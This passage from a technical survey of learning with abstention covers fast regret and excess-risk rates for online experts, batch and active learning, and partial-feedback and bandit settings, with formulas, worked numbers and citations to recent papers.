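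A version of the √T threshold also holds for labels and mistakes. There does not seem to be a published proof, but fair coin flips and two constant experts are enough to show the lower limit. Any learner's expected loss is then T/2 − (½ − c)A, while the better expert loses about 0.4√T less than T/2 on average. To keep regret below a bound B, the learner needs

A ≥ (0.4√T − B)/(½ − c).

At c = 0.49 and B = 17, the minimum is about 38,000 abstentions in a million rounds. The learner in the first table is close to this, averaging about 53,000 on the same labels.

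A small change keeps the number of abstentions near this order for every sequence of labels. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the settings for the midpoint c′ and keeps a running total of its expected loss, which it can compute from the weights and the labels.
2. When this total is at least √((T/2) log N) below every expert's number of mistakes, it stops abstaining.
3. It resets all weights to 1 and plays the rest of the game as the ordinary forecaster, with η = √(8 log N / T).

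The ordinary forecaster's regret in the remaining rounds is at most √((T/2) log N), so the lead covers it and the final regret is at most zero. If the learner never gets that far ahead, its regret is at most (log N)/(1 − 2c), as before. The inequality between regret and abstentions limits how often it can abstain before the switch, and rearranging it gives

A ≤ (4/(1 − 2c))·((log N)/(1 − 2c) + √((T/2) log N) + 1).

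With 1,000 experts, c = 0.4 and a million rounds, the learner abstains at most about 38,000 times, or in under 4% of rounds. At c = 0.49, the limit is about 440,000 abstentions in a million rounds and 3.8 million in a hundred million rounds. The learner gives up only part of its lead over the experts, and the regret bound stays the same.

Regret can stay bounded here because the loss from an abstention is a fixed fraction of the loss from a mistake. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, count abstentions and mistakes separately in a different model, where an opponent inserts cases into a random stream. They prove that when mistakes are of order T^μ, abstentions on the genuine cases are of order T^(1−μ).

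## The same effect when the data are drawn at random

Abstention also gives a fast rate in the batch setting, as Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy proved in 2019. Their result inspired the online one. Here the learner receives n labelled cases at once, chooses a rule, and applies it to new cases without learning further. All the cases, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution unknown to the learner.

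The risk of a rule is its average loss on a new case. For a rule f that always predicts, this is R(f) = Pr(f(X) ≠ Y). For a rule that may abstain, it is

R_c(f) = Pr(f predicts and is wrong) + c · Pr(f abstains).

Excess risk is the learner's risk minus the risk of the best rule in a given set. As in the online game, these rules never abstain. Excess risk corresponds to regret per round, so regret of order √T corresponds to an excess risk of order 1/√n, and bounded regret corresponds to one of order 1/n.

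The VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way, replaces the number of experts. For example, thresholds on a line predict 1 for every number at or above some θ. They can give a single number either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so d is 1. For rules that predict 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it, d is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. When n is at least d, a set of rules with VC dimension d can label n cases in at most (en/d)^d different ways, so an infinite set behaves much like a finite set of N rules with log N about d log(n/d).

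### Why the rule with the fewest errors is a slow choice

The obvious method is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. Its excess risk is of order √(d/n), and without further assumptions no learner that must always predict can guarantee a better rate.

The difficulty arises even with two constant rules. If the label is 1 with probability 0.505, always predicting 1 has a risk of 0.495 and always predicting 0 has a risk of 0.505. After 10,000 cases, the difference between their observed error rates has a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the true difference, so a learner that picks the rule with the lower observed error rate picks the worse one about 16% of the time. A larger difference would be easier to detect, and with a smaller one a wrong choice would add less risk, but in the worst case the expected excess risk after n cases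 is still about 0.17/√n.

This chance variation depends on how often the rules disagree, because a case on which they agree affects both error rates equally. If two rules disagree on a share s of cases, the difference between their observed error rates has a standard deviation of at most √(s/n). The slow rate therefore arises when several rules have close to the lowest error rate but disagree on a large share of cases.

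Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that the slow rate can occur even without noise, when every label is fixed, provided that two rules disagree on infinitely many cases. The distribution can be spread so thinly over these cases that the learner almost never sees the same one twice. If each case's label were fixed beforehand by flipping a slightly biased coin, the learner could not distinguish these labels from noisy ones.

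Recent work has made the ordinary rate more precise by expressing it in terms of L*, the error rate of the best rule in the set. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that empirical risk minimisation and every other learner that must choose its rule from the set are worse than the best possible method by a factor of √(log(1/L*)), which is about 2.1 at L* = 0.01. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner that achieves the best possible order for every fixed L*. Without abstention, this order is √(L*·d/n) + d/n, which is still slow unless the best rule hardly ever errs.

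These rates are guarantees for the worst distribution at each sample size n. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) contrasts them with universal rates, for which the distribution stays fixed as n grows. In the example with two constant rules, the probability of choosing the worse one under a fixed distribution falls exponentially with n. But for any given n, it is still hard to tell which rule is better under another distribution where the difference between them is smaller.

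### Pairs of rules that abstain where they disagree

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm looks for near-best rules that disagree and abstains on the cases where they do. It starts with 2n labelled cases and splits them into two halves:

1. On the first half, it finds a rule g with the fewest errors.
2. It keeps every rule f whose error rate on that half is close enough to g's.
3. It pairs each remaining rule f with g. The pair predicts the common answer where f and g agree and abstains where they disagree.
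4. On the second half, it computes the average loss of every pair, counting each abstention as c, and returns the pair with the lowest loss.

What counts as close enough in the second step depends on how often f and g disagree. Let s be the share of cases in the first half on which they do, and let

τ² = (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The algorithm keeps f if its error rate exceeds g's by at most a constant times τ² + τ√s. Rules that disagree more often have a larger allowance, because chance has more influence on the comparison between them. The rule g also forms a pair with itself, so the algorithm can decide never to abstain.

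For example, suppose the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rules are thresholds. The label is 1 with probability 0.1 below 0.40, with probability 0.9 above 0.55, and with probability 0.5 in between. Every threshold from 0.40 to 0.55 has the same risk, 0.16, so chance determines which one makes the fewest errors in the first half. If it is 0.43, the pair of 0.43 and 0.55 predicts 0 below 0.43 and 1 above 0.55, and abstains on the 12% of cases in between. At c = 0.49, the pair's risk is 0.1588, slightly below that of every threshold.

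With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's excess risk is at most a constant times

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (n(½ − c)).

The theorem holds for every distribution and does not require the set to contain the best possible rule. If c is below ¼, the algorithm uses the pair it would choose at c = ¼, which changes only the constant.

*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) simplifies the algorithm so that it uses the same data for both steps. It also gives explicit constants, but they are too large for practical use. For thresholds with c = 0.49 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the excess risk is above 3 after a million labelled cases, even though risk cannot exceed 1. After a hundred million cases, the bound is 0.04.

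### How abstention acts as curvature

If the two labels are 0 and 1 and an abstention counts as ½, a pair's answer is the average of the answers of f and g. Where the rules disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average loss is ½, while abstaining costs only c. Where they agree, the pair has the same loss as each of them. Therefore

R_c(pair) = (R(f) + R(g))/2 − (½ − c) · Pr(f and g disagree).

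This is the curvature described earlier. The loss at the midpoint of two predictions is lower than the average of their losses, and the difference grows with the distance between the predictions.

Let Δ be the largest share of cases on which any two of the remaining rules disagree. With high probability, the best rule in the set is among the remaining ones, and all of these have an excess risk of at most K(τ√Δ + τ²) for some constant K. At least one of them must disagree with g on a share of at least Δ/2. The formula for pairs then shows that pairing this rule with g saves at least (½ − c)Δ/2. Choosing the pair from a finite sample adds another error of order τ√Δ + τ², so with a larger K the learner's excess risk is at most

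K(τ√Δ + τ²) − (½ − c)Δ/2.

The cost grows with the square root of Δ and the saving grows in proportion to Δ, as in the AdaHedge proof for the online game. At the worst value of Δ, the bound is K²τ²/(1 − 2c) + Kτ², which is of the order stated in the theorem. If the remaining rules disagree more widely than this, the saving exceeds the cost and the learner has a lower risk than the best rule in the set.

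The factor 1/(n(½ − c)) is unavoidable. Suppose two rules disagree on one rare kind of case and are always right on the rest. At c = 0.49, let these rare cases make up a share 625/n of the total, and let one answer be right in 52% of them. The sample contains about 625 such cases, too few to identify the favoured answer reliably, and a learner that follows the majority picks the wrong one about 16% of the time. Abstaining on these cases is also worse than giving the favoured answer. The earlier calculation for the lower bound on regret shows that, for at least one of the two possible choices of favoured answer, every learner has an expected excess risk of at least about 2/n. For other values of c, choosing the frequency and the bias in the same way gives a lower bound of about 0.04/(n(1 − 2c)).

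### When abstentions become rare

The theorem does not imply that the learner abstains less often as it gets more data. With two constant rules and fair-coin labels, the learner abstains on every case once n is large, because abstaining is the best option.

Abstentions do become rare under the Bernstein condition, by which a rule that is almost as good as the best one must almost always agree with it. Both rules in the chosen pair are near-best, so they rarely disagree with the best rule or with each other. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy show that the share of cases on which the learner abstains is, with high probability, at most of order

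(B^(2/α) · (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n)^(α/(2−α)),

where B and α are the constants in the condition. At α = 1, doubling the training data roughly halves the share of abstentions. At α = ½, reducing the share tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data. At α = 0 the bound does not shrink at all.

If the learner tosses a coin whenever it would abstain, it has the same rate as empirical risk minimisation, up to a logarithmic factor in the general case. It also has that method's faster rates when the Bernstein condition holds, but Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy know of no natural example in which the condition holds and the best possible rule is outside the set. The algorithm therefore has little disadvantage beyond the extra computation, and its abstentions show which cases cause the slow rate.

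### Turning abstentions back into predictions

A learner that must always answer can still have a fast rate if any two rules in the set disagree on only finitely many cases and no label is close to a coin flip. Let D be the largest number of cases on which two rules disagree, and let h be the margin in Massart's condition, so that the more likely label always has a probability of at least (1 + h)/2. The best possible rule may be outside the set.

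The learner first runs the algorithm for pairs with the abstention cost set to c = (1 − h)/2. The chosen pair abstains on at most D cases. The learner then takes a fresh sample and, for each of these cases, predicts the label that appears most often. A learner that knew the likelier label would be wrong with probability at most (1 − h)/2. This is exactly the cost assigned to an abstention, so replacing abstentions with the likelier labels does not increase the loss. Errors in estimating these labels add a term of order D/(nh), and the excess risk is at most of order

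(d log(n/d) + D + log(1/δ))/(nh).

In the machine example from the previous section, each rule labels at most one machine as faulty, so two rules disagree on at most two machines. The learner needs to settle at most two cases by majority vote, even if hundreds of machines are faulty. For thresholds on a line, D is infinite and the method fails.

Kääriäinen's construction shows that this failure is unavoidable. If D is infinite, the slow rate occurs for some distributions even without noise. It also occurs if labels may be arbitrarily close to coin flips, so a fast rate for every distribution of cases requires both a finite D and a positive h.

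When there is no noise, memorising is enough. The learner repeats the stored label for any case it has seen before and follows one fixed rule from the set for all others. Its expected excess risk is at most D/(n + 1), or 0.02 for the machines after 99 training cases.

### Fewer labels through active learning

In many applications unlabelled cases are plentiful, but each label requires a person's time. An active learner sees a large pool of unlabelled cases and chooses which labels to request. The fewer labels it needs to reach an excess risk of at most ε, the better it performs.

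Active learning can reduce the number of labels exponentially when a threshold rule is always right. A learner that receives labels for random cases needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reach an error rate of ε, or 1,000 for an error rate of 0.001. An active learner can find the threshold by binary search, halving the remaining range with each label, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels, or about ten for the same error rate.

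Noise eliminates the saving, as Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy illustrate with a single case. Its label is 1 with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and the learner does not know which. One of the two rules predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. The better rule has a risk of ½ − ε and the worse one has an excess risk of 2ε, so the learner must find out which label is more likely. This takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, or about a million for ε = 0.001. Choosing which cases to label does not help because there is only one.

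A learner that may abstain needs no labels at all in this example. Its risk is c, so its excess risk is

c − (½ − ε) = ε − (½ − c),

which is below ε for every c below one half. At c = 0.49 and ε = 0.001, the abstaining learner has a risk of 0.49, while the better rule has a risk of 0.499.

If the label is instead further from even odds, for example with a probability of 0.55, abstaining at 0.49 is worse than the better rule's risk of 0.45. But the learner can then find the likelier label with a few hundred to a few thousand label requests, depending on the confidence required. The difficult biases are about the size of ½ − c, and detecting them takes on the order of 1/(½ − c)² labels, regardless of ε.

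Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy extend this reasoning to any set of rules with a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm begins with the whole set and repeats the following steps, drawing twice as many unlabelled cases each time:

1. It requests labels only for cases on which some of the remaining rules disagree.
2. It finds the remaining rule with the fewest errors and removes the rules that do too much worse.
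3. It measures the largest share of cases on which two of the remaining rules disagree. If this share exceeds a limit of order τ²/(½ − c)², it forms pairs as before, returns the best one and stops.

If the algorithm stops early, the pair it returns almost certainly has a lower risk than the best rule in the set. This follows from the bound for pairs, in which the saving from abstention exceeds the estimation error once the rules disagree widely enough. If the algorithm doesn't stop early, the remaining rules are all close to each other, and learning is about as easy as it would be with little noise. The limit roughly halves each time the number of cases doubles, so each repetition needs a similar number of labels. About log(1/ε) repetitions are enough, after which the algorithm also returns its best pair.

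This argument requires that rules which are individually close to the best one do not together disagree on a large region. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how much larger that region can be than the distance between the rules. For thresholds it is at most 2, since the region extends an equal distance to either side of the best threshold. Ignoring constants, the total number of labels is at most

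θ · (d log²(d/((½ − c)ε)) + log²(1/δ)) / (½ − c)².

At c = 0.49, the factor 1/(½ − c)² is 10,000. The algorithm for random labels needs on the order of 1/((½ − c)ε) labels, so an active learner saves labels only if ε is well below ½ − c. The saving also disappears for sets of rules with a very large θ.

The learner can again turn abstentions into predictions when D is finite and every label has a margin of h. The pair abstains on at most D cases, and for each one the learner requests up to 2 log(6D/δ)/h² labels and takes the majority. With D = 2, h = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this is about 355 labels per case. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy acknowledge that few interesting sets of rules meet all the conditions for exponential savings without abstention.

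### An efficient algorithm that abstains only near even odds

Both algorithms for pairs need to find the rule with the fewest training errors, which is computationally intractable in general, even for linear rules. They may also abstain on an easy case if the two rules in the pair disagree there. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) avoids both problems but requires a stronger assumption.

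Their learner starts with a set of functions that estimate the probability of label 1 for each case, and the set must contain the true probability function. The algorithm works in stages. At the start of each stage, it finds the function with the smallest total squared error on the labels so far and keeps all functions whose error is not much larger. For every new case, the remaining functions give a range of possible probabilities. At c = 0.4, Chow's rule abstains when the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the algorithm uses the range as follows:

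| Range of estimates | Answer | Does the learner request the label? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.58 | Abstain, because the whole range is inside Chow's band | No |
| 0.55 to 0.90 | Predict 1, because the whole range is above ½ | No |
| 0.45 to 0.70 | Predict with the best-fitting function for now | Yes |

The learner requests a label only if the range includes ½ and extends beyond Chow's band. Such a range is wider than ½ − c, and ranges this wide become rare as the learner collects labels.

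With high probability, the true function is never removed, so the true probability lies within the range for every case. The learner therefore abstains only if the probability is between c and 1 − c, where abstaining is the best choice. Zhu and Nowak call this proper abstention. At c = 0.49, the learner abstains on a case only if the likelier label has a probability of at most 51%. If the likelier label's probability is above 51% in every case, the learner never abstains. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner may still abstain, although under Massart's condition it does so on at most a fraction 4ε/h of cases when the best possible rule is in the set and ½ − c is at most h/4.

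The number of labels is at most of order θ·P/(½ − c)² times roughly the cube of log(1/ε). Here P is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values, and θ is a disagreement coefficient for such functions. For linear functions of k numbers, θ is at most k for any distribution of the cases, and P is of order k. The classifier-based coefficient in the earlier result has a known bound for linear rules only under special conditions, such as when the cases are spread uniformly over a sphere.

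The algorithm mainly computes least-squares fits, which are easy for linear functions. If the set of functions is convex, it needs on the order of θ·P/(ε(½ − c)) fits, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of fits, unlike the number of labels, is not logarithmic in 1/ε.

Abstention also keeps the learner from wasting labels on cases that are fair coin flips, where no answer is better than any other. A learner that requests a label whenever it can't determine which answer is more likely will keep requesting labels for these cases. Zhu and Nowak construct problems in which every such learner has an expected excess risk of at least order 1/M after M labels. Their algorithm reaches any chosen ε on these problems with a number of labels that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), because it stops requesting labels once the range is inside Chow's band.

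At the end, the learner can again replace each abstention with a coin toss. If ½ − c is chosen to suit the noise, the learner needs on the order of 1/h² labels under Massart's condition and ε^(−2(1−α)) under Tsybakov's. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), these are the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors.

For a finite set of functions, a variant of the algorithm needs a number of labels that does not depend on ε. That number is of order e·log(|F|/δ)/(½ − c)², where |F| is the number of functions and e is the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of cases can keep revealing something new. With a single case, ε drops out because about 1/(½ − c)² labels are enough to show either that one answer is more likely or that the probability is inside Chow's band, and either finding gives the learner an answer with no excess risk.

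This works only because the benchmark never abstains. Near a probability of ½ + (½ − c)/2, both predicting 1 and abstaining are acceptable, so the learner can tolerate an estimation error of order ½ − c. If the benchmark could abstain, the learner would have to decide whether the probability lies inside Chow's band. Zhu and Nowak show that this again takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. Letting the benchmark abstain also brings back the slow rate in the online game.

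Assuming that the set contains the true probability function is a strong assumption. Zhu and Nowak relax it to allow an error of at most κ in every estimated probability, but their guarantee then requires κ to be no larger than ε. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm works for any distribution without this assumption, but it may be impossible to run, while Zhu and Nowak's is efficient.

### Comparison with the online game

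The main differences are in what each learner assumes and whether it needs coin flips:

| Result | Cases and labels | Set of rules | Coin flips | Guarantee, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neu and Zhivotovskiy | Arbitrary | N experts | Necessary | Regret (log N)/(1 − 2c) |
| Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy | Independent draws | VC dimension d | None | Excess risk d log(n/d)/(n(½ − c)) |
| Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy | Independent draws | VC dimension d, small θ | None | Labels grow as log²(1/ε) |
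| Zhu and Nowak | Independent draws | Contains the true probabilities | None | Labels grow as log³(1/ε) |

Only the online learner needs to randomize, because independent draws do not depend on the learner's predictions. Such draws also let the batch learner's excess risk for thresholds on a line fall almost as fast as 1/n, whereas an online opponent can cause regret proportional to T.

For a finite set of experts, the conversion described for the lower bound on regret turns the online forecaster into a batch learner whose expected excess risk is at most the regret bound divided by T. With 1,000 experts, c = 0.49 and 100,000 cases, the risk bound is 0.0017, compared with 0.0059 for the ordinary forecaster. Unlike Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's theorem, this guarantee covers only the average excess risk, and the learner is still randomized.

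Zhu and Nowak's variant for finite sets also works in an intermediate setting, where an opponent may choose each case after seeing what happened before. The label must still be random, with a probability given by one of the functions in the set, so the opponent can't choose it to contradict the learner's answer. The variant bounds both the learner's regret and the number of labels it requests in this setting.

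## When the correct label is not always revealed

The bounds so far assume that the learner sees the correct label after every round, even when it abstains. In many applications, the learner sees the label only after certain actions. A voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase a question may never get feedback on its first interpretation, so it sees labels only when it answers. A sensor that classifies easy cases itself and abstains on hard ones, sending them to a larger model, gets reliable labels only for the hard cases.

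If abstaining hides the correct label, a modified algorithm keeps the fast rate as long as the experts always answer. If the label is revealed only when the learner abstains, no regret bound of order log N is possible.

### Labels hidden after an abstention

Cortes and colleagues study the first situation, with experts that may also abstain. In each round the learner draws one expert at random and copies its action. If the expert answers, the learner sees the label and can compute every expert's loss. If the expert abstains, the learner knows only the losses of the experts that abstained, which are all c.

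A feedback graph describes this, with a point for each expert and an arrow from expert i to expert j if following i reveals the loss of j. Two experts that both answer, or both abstain, have arrows between them in both directions. An answering expert has an arrow to each abstaining expert, but there is no arrow back. The graph changes from round to round because the current case determines which experts abstain.

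The algorithm, EXP3-ABS, corrects for the missing labels with importance weighting. Let P be the share of the weight on experts that answer, which is also the probability that the learner sees the label. When it does, the algorithm divides the loss of every answering expert by P. At P = 0.2, a wrong expert is charged five mistakes one time in five, so the average charge is right. The charges vary more than the true losses, but only the answering experts are affected, and they hold just a share P of the weight. The extra loss from hedging is therefore at most η(1 + c²)/2 per round, and with the best η

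R_T ≤ √(2(c² + 1)·T·log N).

With 1,000 experts, c = 0.49 and a million rounds, this is about 4,140 mistakes, compared with 1,858 for the slow-rate bound when every label is visible.

### Which change costs the fast rate

The game of Cortes and colleagues differs from the original in two ways: the experts may abstain, and some labels are hidden. Letting the experts abstain is enough to bring back the slow rate, as shown earlier. Neu and Zhivotovskiy say it is unclear whether the techniques of Cortes and colleagues could be refined to give fast rates. A short derivation shows that if the experts must always answer, the fast rate is still achievable with hidden labels.

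The original algorithm needs a change. It always abstains when the experts are tied, so with two constant experts it abstains in the first round and receives no label. The experts therefore stay tied, and the algorithm abstains in every later round. If every label is 1, its regret is cT.

Suppose instead that the learner tosses a fair coin in each round to choose between the abstaining algorithm and the ordinary forecaster. If s is again the minority's share of the weight, the learner abstains with probability s, predicts the minority label with probability s/2 and otherwise predicts the majority label. At p = 0.7, these probabilities are 30%, 15% and 55%. Since s is at most ½, the learner sees the label at least half the time, even when the experts are tied.

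When it sees the label, it multiplies the weight of every wrong expert by e^(−η/(1−s)), which corrects for the chance of seeing nothing. When it abstains, it leaves the weights alone. Its expected loss is the average for the two algorithms,

r − (½ − c)·s.

The saving is half as large as before. For small η, the correction also raises the extra loss from hedging, from (η/2)·s(1 − s) to (η/2)·s. Both quantities are now proportional to s, so a constant learning rate can still balance them. With η = (1 − 2c)/2, the saving is ηs. An exact calculation puts the extra loss from hedging at no more than 0.72·ηs for either label and any c between 0 and ½. The expected loss is therefore at most the average mix loss, and summing over the rounds as before gives

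R_T ≤ 2(log N)/(1 − 2c).

With 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, the bound is 691 mistakes. This is four times the bound with visible labels, but it still does not depend on T.

Blanchard and colleagues also find that hidden labels do little harm in their model, where an opponent inserts cases into a random stream and a fixed rule determines every label. If the opponent chooses its cases in advance, hiding the label when the learner abstains leaves the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions the same, up to constant factors. Their learner narrows down the possible rules only after a mistake, when the label is visible. It estimates its remaining uncertainty from the cases, which it always observes.

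### The bias problem with random data

When the cases are random, a learner can often do better by keeping an average loss for each expert and following the one that looks best. But hidden labels can distort these averages. Cortes and colleagues illustrate this with two experts, and the following numbers fit their example.

Cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and abstaining costs 0.3. Below ½, both experts answer. The first is wrong in 10% of those cases and the second in 30%. Above ½, the first expert abstains, while the second answers and is always right. The second expert is better overall, with an average loss of 0.15 compared with 0.20.

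If the learner happens to see cases below ½ first, it prefers the first expert. It then abstains whenever a case is above ½, so it never sees the second expert do well there. The first expert's observed average settles at 0.20 and the second's stays near 0.30. The learner therefore keeps following the first expert and loses 0.05 more per round than the second, or 500 mistakes over 10,000 rounds.

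EXP3-ABS avoids this because it keeps some chance of following each expert and corrects for how small that chance is. UCB (upper confidence bounds), the usual method for random data, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each expert's average loss and follows the expert with the lowest result. It makes no correction like the one in EXP3-ABS, and Cortes and colleagues prove that it can have regret proportional to T if it uses every loss it observes.

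A safe alternative is to use expert j's loss after following expert i only if j abstains whenever i does. Then, when i abstains and the label is hidden, j's loss is known to be c. This avoids the bias but discards much of the information, since few pairs of experts meet the condition exactly.

The UCB-GT algorithm therefore also uses pairs that almost meet this condition. It estimates how often j answers when i abstains, which requires no labels, and accepts the pair if this is rare enough. If the label is missing in a round where j answers and i abstains, the algorithm records a loss of 0 for j. This makes its estimate of j's loss slightly too low, so missing labels don't keep it from trying j.

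For a fixed distribution, the regret of UCB-GT grows like log T, multiplied by a factor that depends on the gaps between each expert's expected loss and the best expert's. For a group of experts that share their losses, this factor is the largest gap divided by the square of the smallest. Unlike the fast rate, the bound therefore depends on the distribution, and it becomes useless when the gaps are very small. In tests on ten datasets, with 2,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, UCB-GT had lower regret than both ordinary UCB and the version that uses only the safe pairs. On most datasets, its regret was close to that of a learner that saw every label.

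### Labels seen only after an abstention

In the second situation, a learner that becomes confident almost stops learning. Suppose the original algorithm runs with c = 0.49, η = 0.04 and two constant experts, and updates its weights only when it abstains. Once one expert has made 200 fewer mistakes than the other on the labels seen so far, the learner abstains in only 0.07% of rounds. If that expert is wrong in every later round, the learner makes about 1,500 mistakes on average before it sees another label, unless someone audits its answers at extra cost.

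A learner can avoid this by abstaining more often than its own uncertainty requires, but then unnecessary abstentions add to its loss. This rules out a bound of order log N, even if the experts never abstain. Suppose there are 2,000 machines, each tested 500 times in a million rounds, and each abstention adds a loss of 0.25. Either every machine passes all its tests, or a single machine fails all of its tests. One expert predicts that no machine will fail, and for each machine there is another expert who predicts that only that machine will fail. One of these experts is therefore right in every round.

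If no machine is faulty, each abstention adds 0.25 to the regret and each false alarm adds 1, so a learner with regret below 250 abstains or raises an alarm fewer than 1,000 times on average. For at least one machine, the learner then has a more than even chance of predicting a pass in all 500 tests. If that machine is the faulty one, the learner sees nothing that would change its predictions, and its expected regret is above 250. Every learner therefore has a regret of at least 250 in one of the two situations, compared with a bound of 8 if it saw every label.

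In general, with about √(T/c) machines, the regret is at least √(cT)/2. Because the number of experts grows with T in this construction, the result does not rule out a regret bound that is proportional to N but independent of T.

### Mistakes against excess abstentions

Gangrade and colleagues reach their trade-off between mistakes and excess abstentions, T^μ against T^(1−μ), under this second kind of feedback. Their algorithm is simple. It keeps a list of the classifiers that it has not yet seen make a mistake, and proceeds as follows:

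1. If all classifiers on the list agree, either on a label or on abstaining, the learner does the same.
2. If they disagree, it abstains with a fixed probability q. It then sees the label and removes every classifier that gave a wrong answer.
3. Otherwise it gives any answer that some classifier on the list proposes.

The benchmark classifier makes no mistakes, so it always stays on the list, and the learner is never wrong when all the classifiers on the list agree. The learner's excess abstentions come only from the second step and average at most qT. Each mistake in the third step is also a mistake by some classifier on the list. A classifier makes on average fewer than 1/q such mistakes before the learner abstains on one by chance and removes the classifier. With N classifiers, the learner therefore makes fewer than N/q mistakes on average. For 100 classifiers, a million rounds and q =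 0.01, the learner averages at most 10,000 mistakes and 10,000 excess abstentions.

The lower bound needs only one kind of case, where one classifier answers and another abstains. Suppose the answering classifier either is always right or errs with a small probability γ. If γ is about 1/K, a learner that abstains only K times when the classifier is always right is likely to see no mistake when the classifier sometimes errs. It then keeps answering and makes on the order of T/K mistakes over T rounds. With K = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the proof guarantees at least 134 mistakes on average.

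The bound on mistakes is proportional to N, whereas bounds with full feedback grow only with log N. Gangrade and colleagues achieve a logarithmic dependence with the same trade-off in T when the data are random, although their bound on excess abstentions then cannot go below order √T. Against an adversary, they achieve it by penalizing abstentions and using exponential-type weights, but mistakes and excess abstentions are then both of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. It is an open question whether an algorithm can combine the √T rate with a logarithmic dependence on N against an adversary.

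### Prediction with few label requests

In label-efficient prediction, the learner answers in every round and decides separately whether to request the label. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Gábor Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz analysed this game in 2005. If the learner requests each label with probability m/T and divides the losses it sees by that probability, its regret is at most

T·√(2(log N)/m).

With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 3,700 mistakes if the learner requests every label and 11,800 if it requests a tenth of them. The regret bound and the number of requests are equal at about 24,000. This value grows like T^(2/3), which Gangrade and colleagues cite as the best possible rate when both the regret and the number of requests must be small.

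Their game allows √T for both because its benchmark classifier makes no mistakes, so one observed mistake is enough to rule out a classifier. In label-efficient prediction, even the best expert may be wrong almost half the time, so the learner needs many labels to distinguish it from a slightly worse one.

These rates are for the worst case. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) adjusts the probability of requesting a label during the game. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, the regret was only slightly higher than when every label was revealed, and the number of requests grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

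### When feedback covers only the chosen action

In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues (2024), in *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice*, add the option to abstain, which always earns zero. Rewards for the other actions lie between −1 and 1, and the experts may recommend abstaining.

Their algorithm, CBA, competes with combinations of experts that specialise in different cases. Suppose ten experts each recommend a good action for a different tenth of the cases and abstain on the rest. The older method EXP4 competes with weighted averages of the experts, and an equal average earns only a tenth of what the ten could earn together. CBA competes with their full sum. If K is the number of actions other than abstaining, and the benchmark combines M non-overlapping groups of cases chosen from N possible groups, CBA's expected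 reward falls short of the benchmark's by at most

√(2M·(log N)·(6K + 1)·T).

*Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (2024) covers bandits with random rewards, where the learner may decline a reward before seeing it. Depending on the version of the problem, declining either adds a fixed amount to the regret or earns a fixed reward. The regret bounds are optimal both in the long run for fixed reward distributions and in the worst case.

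*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies bandit methods to language models. The model produces an answer with a confidence score, and the learner shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The user then indicates whether the answer was right, but does not supply the correct one. The aim is to keep the proportion of shown answers that are wrong below a chosen level, such as 10%, without abstaining more than necessary.

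The learner chooses among a fixed set of thresholds and can learn about several of them from each result. If it shows an answer with a score of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same result. If it abstains, every threshold above the score would also have led it to abstain. With this information, Lee and colleagues obtain regret of order √(T log H) for H thresholds over T rounds, the same order as with full feedback. The regret combines wrong answers and abstentions, and the bound also limits how far the share of wrong answers can exceed the chosen level. This excess shrinks like 1/√T as long as the learner keeps answering a fixed share of the questions. With 1,000 thresholds and 60,000 rounds, the number of wrong answers exceeds the permitted number by at most about 5% of all rounds, at 95% confidence.

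In the experiments, the error rate among the answers shown sometimes noticeably exceeded the limit. With a 10% limit and 80% of the questions drawn from the harder of two datasets, between 11% and 14% of the answers shown were wrong after 60,000 rounds. In a conversation where other language models simulated the user and judged the answers, the error rate under the same limit was about 11% after 15,000 rounds, compared with 19% when the model answered everything.

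### A bound that does not grow with T

*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) has a bound that can be independent of T under partial feedback, but it limits the number of queries instead of giving them a price. In a queried round, the learner finds out which action is best before it acts. It gets no feedback in the other rounds. With n actions and k queries, where k is at least of order √(T log T), the regret is at most

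2·min(T·√(2(log n)/k), T²(log n)/k²).

If the learner queries a tenth of the rounds, the second term becomes 200·log n, or about 1,380 for 1,000 actions, however long the game lasts. Much as with abstention, this is because the learner can choose the best action in each queried round, while the benchmark has to use the same action throughout.

The bound does not include any loss for the queries. In a million rounds, a learner that queries a tenth of the time makes 100,000 queries. At a loss of 0.25 each, they would add 25,000 to its total loss, and this amount grows in proportion to T. The bound for labels hidden after an abstention omits no such loss.

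## Setting the price when a person takes the hard cases

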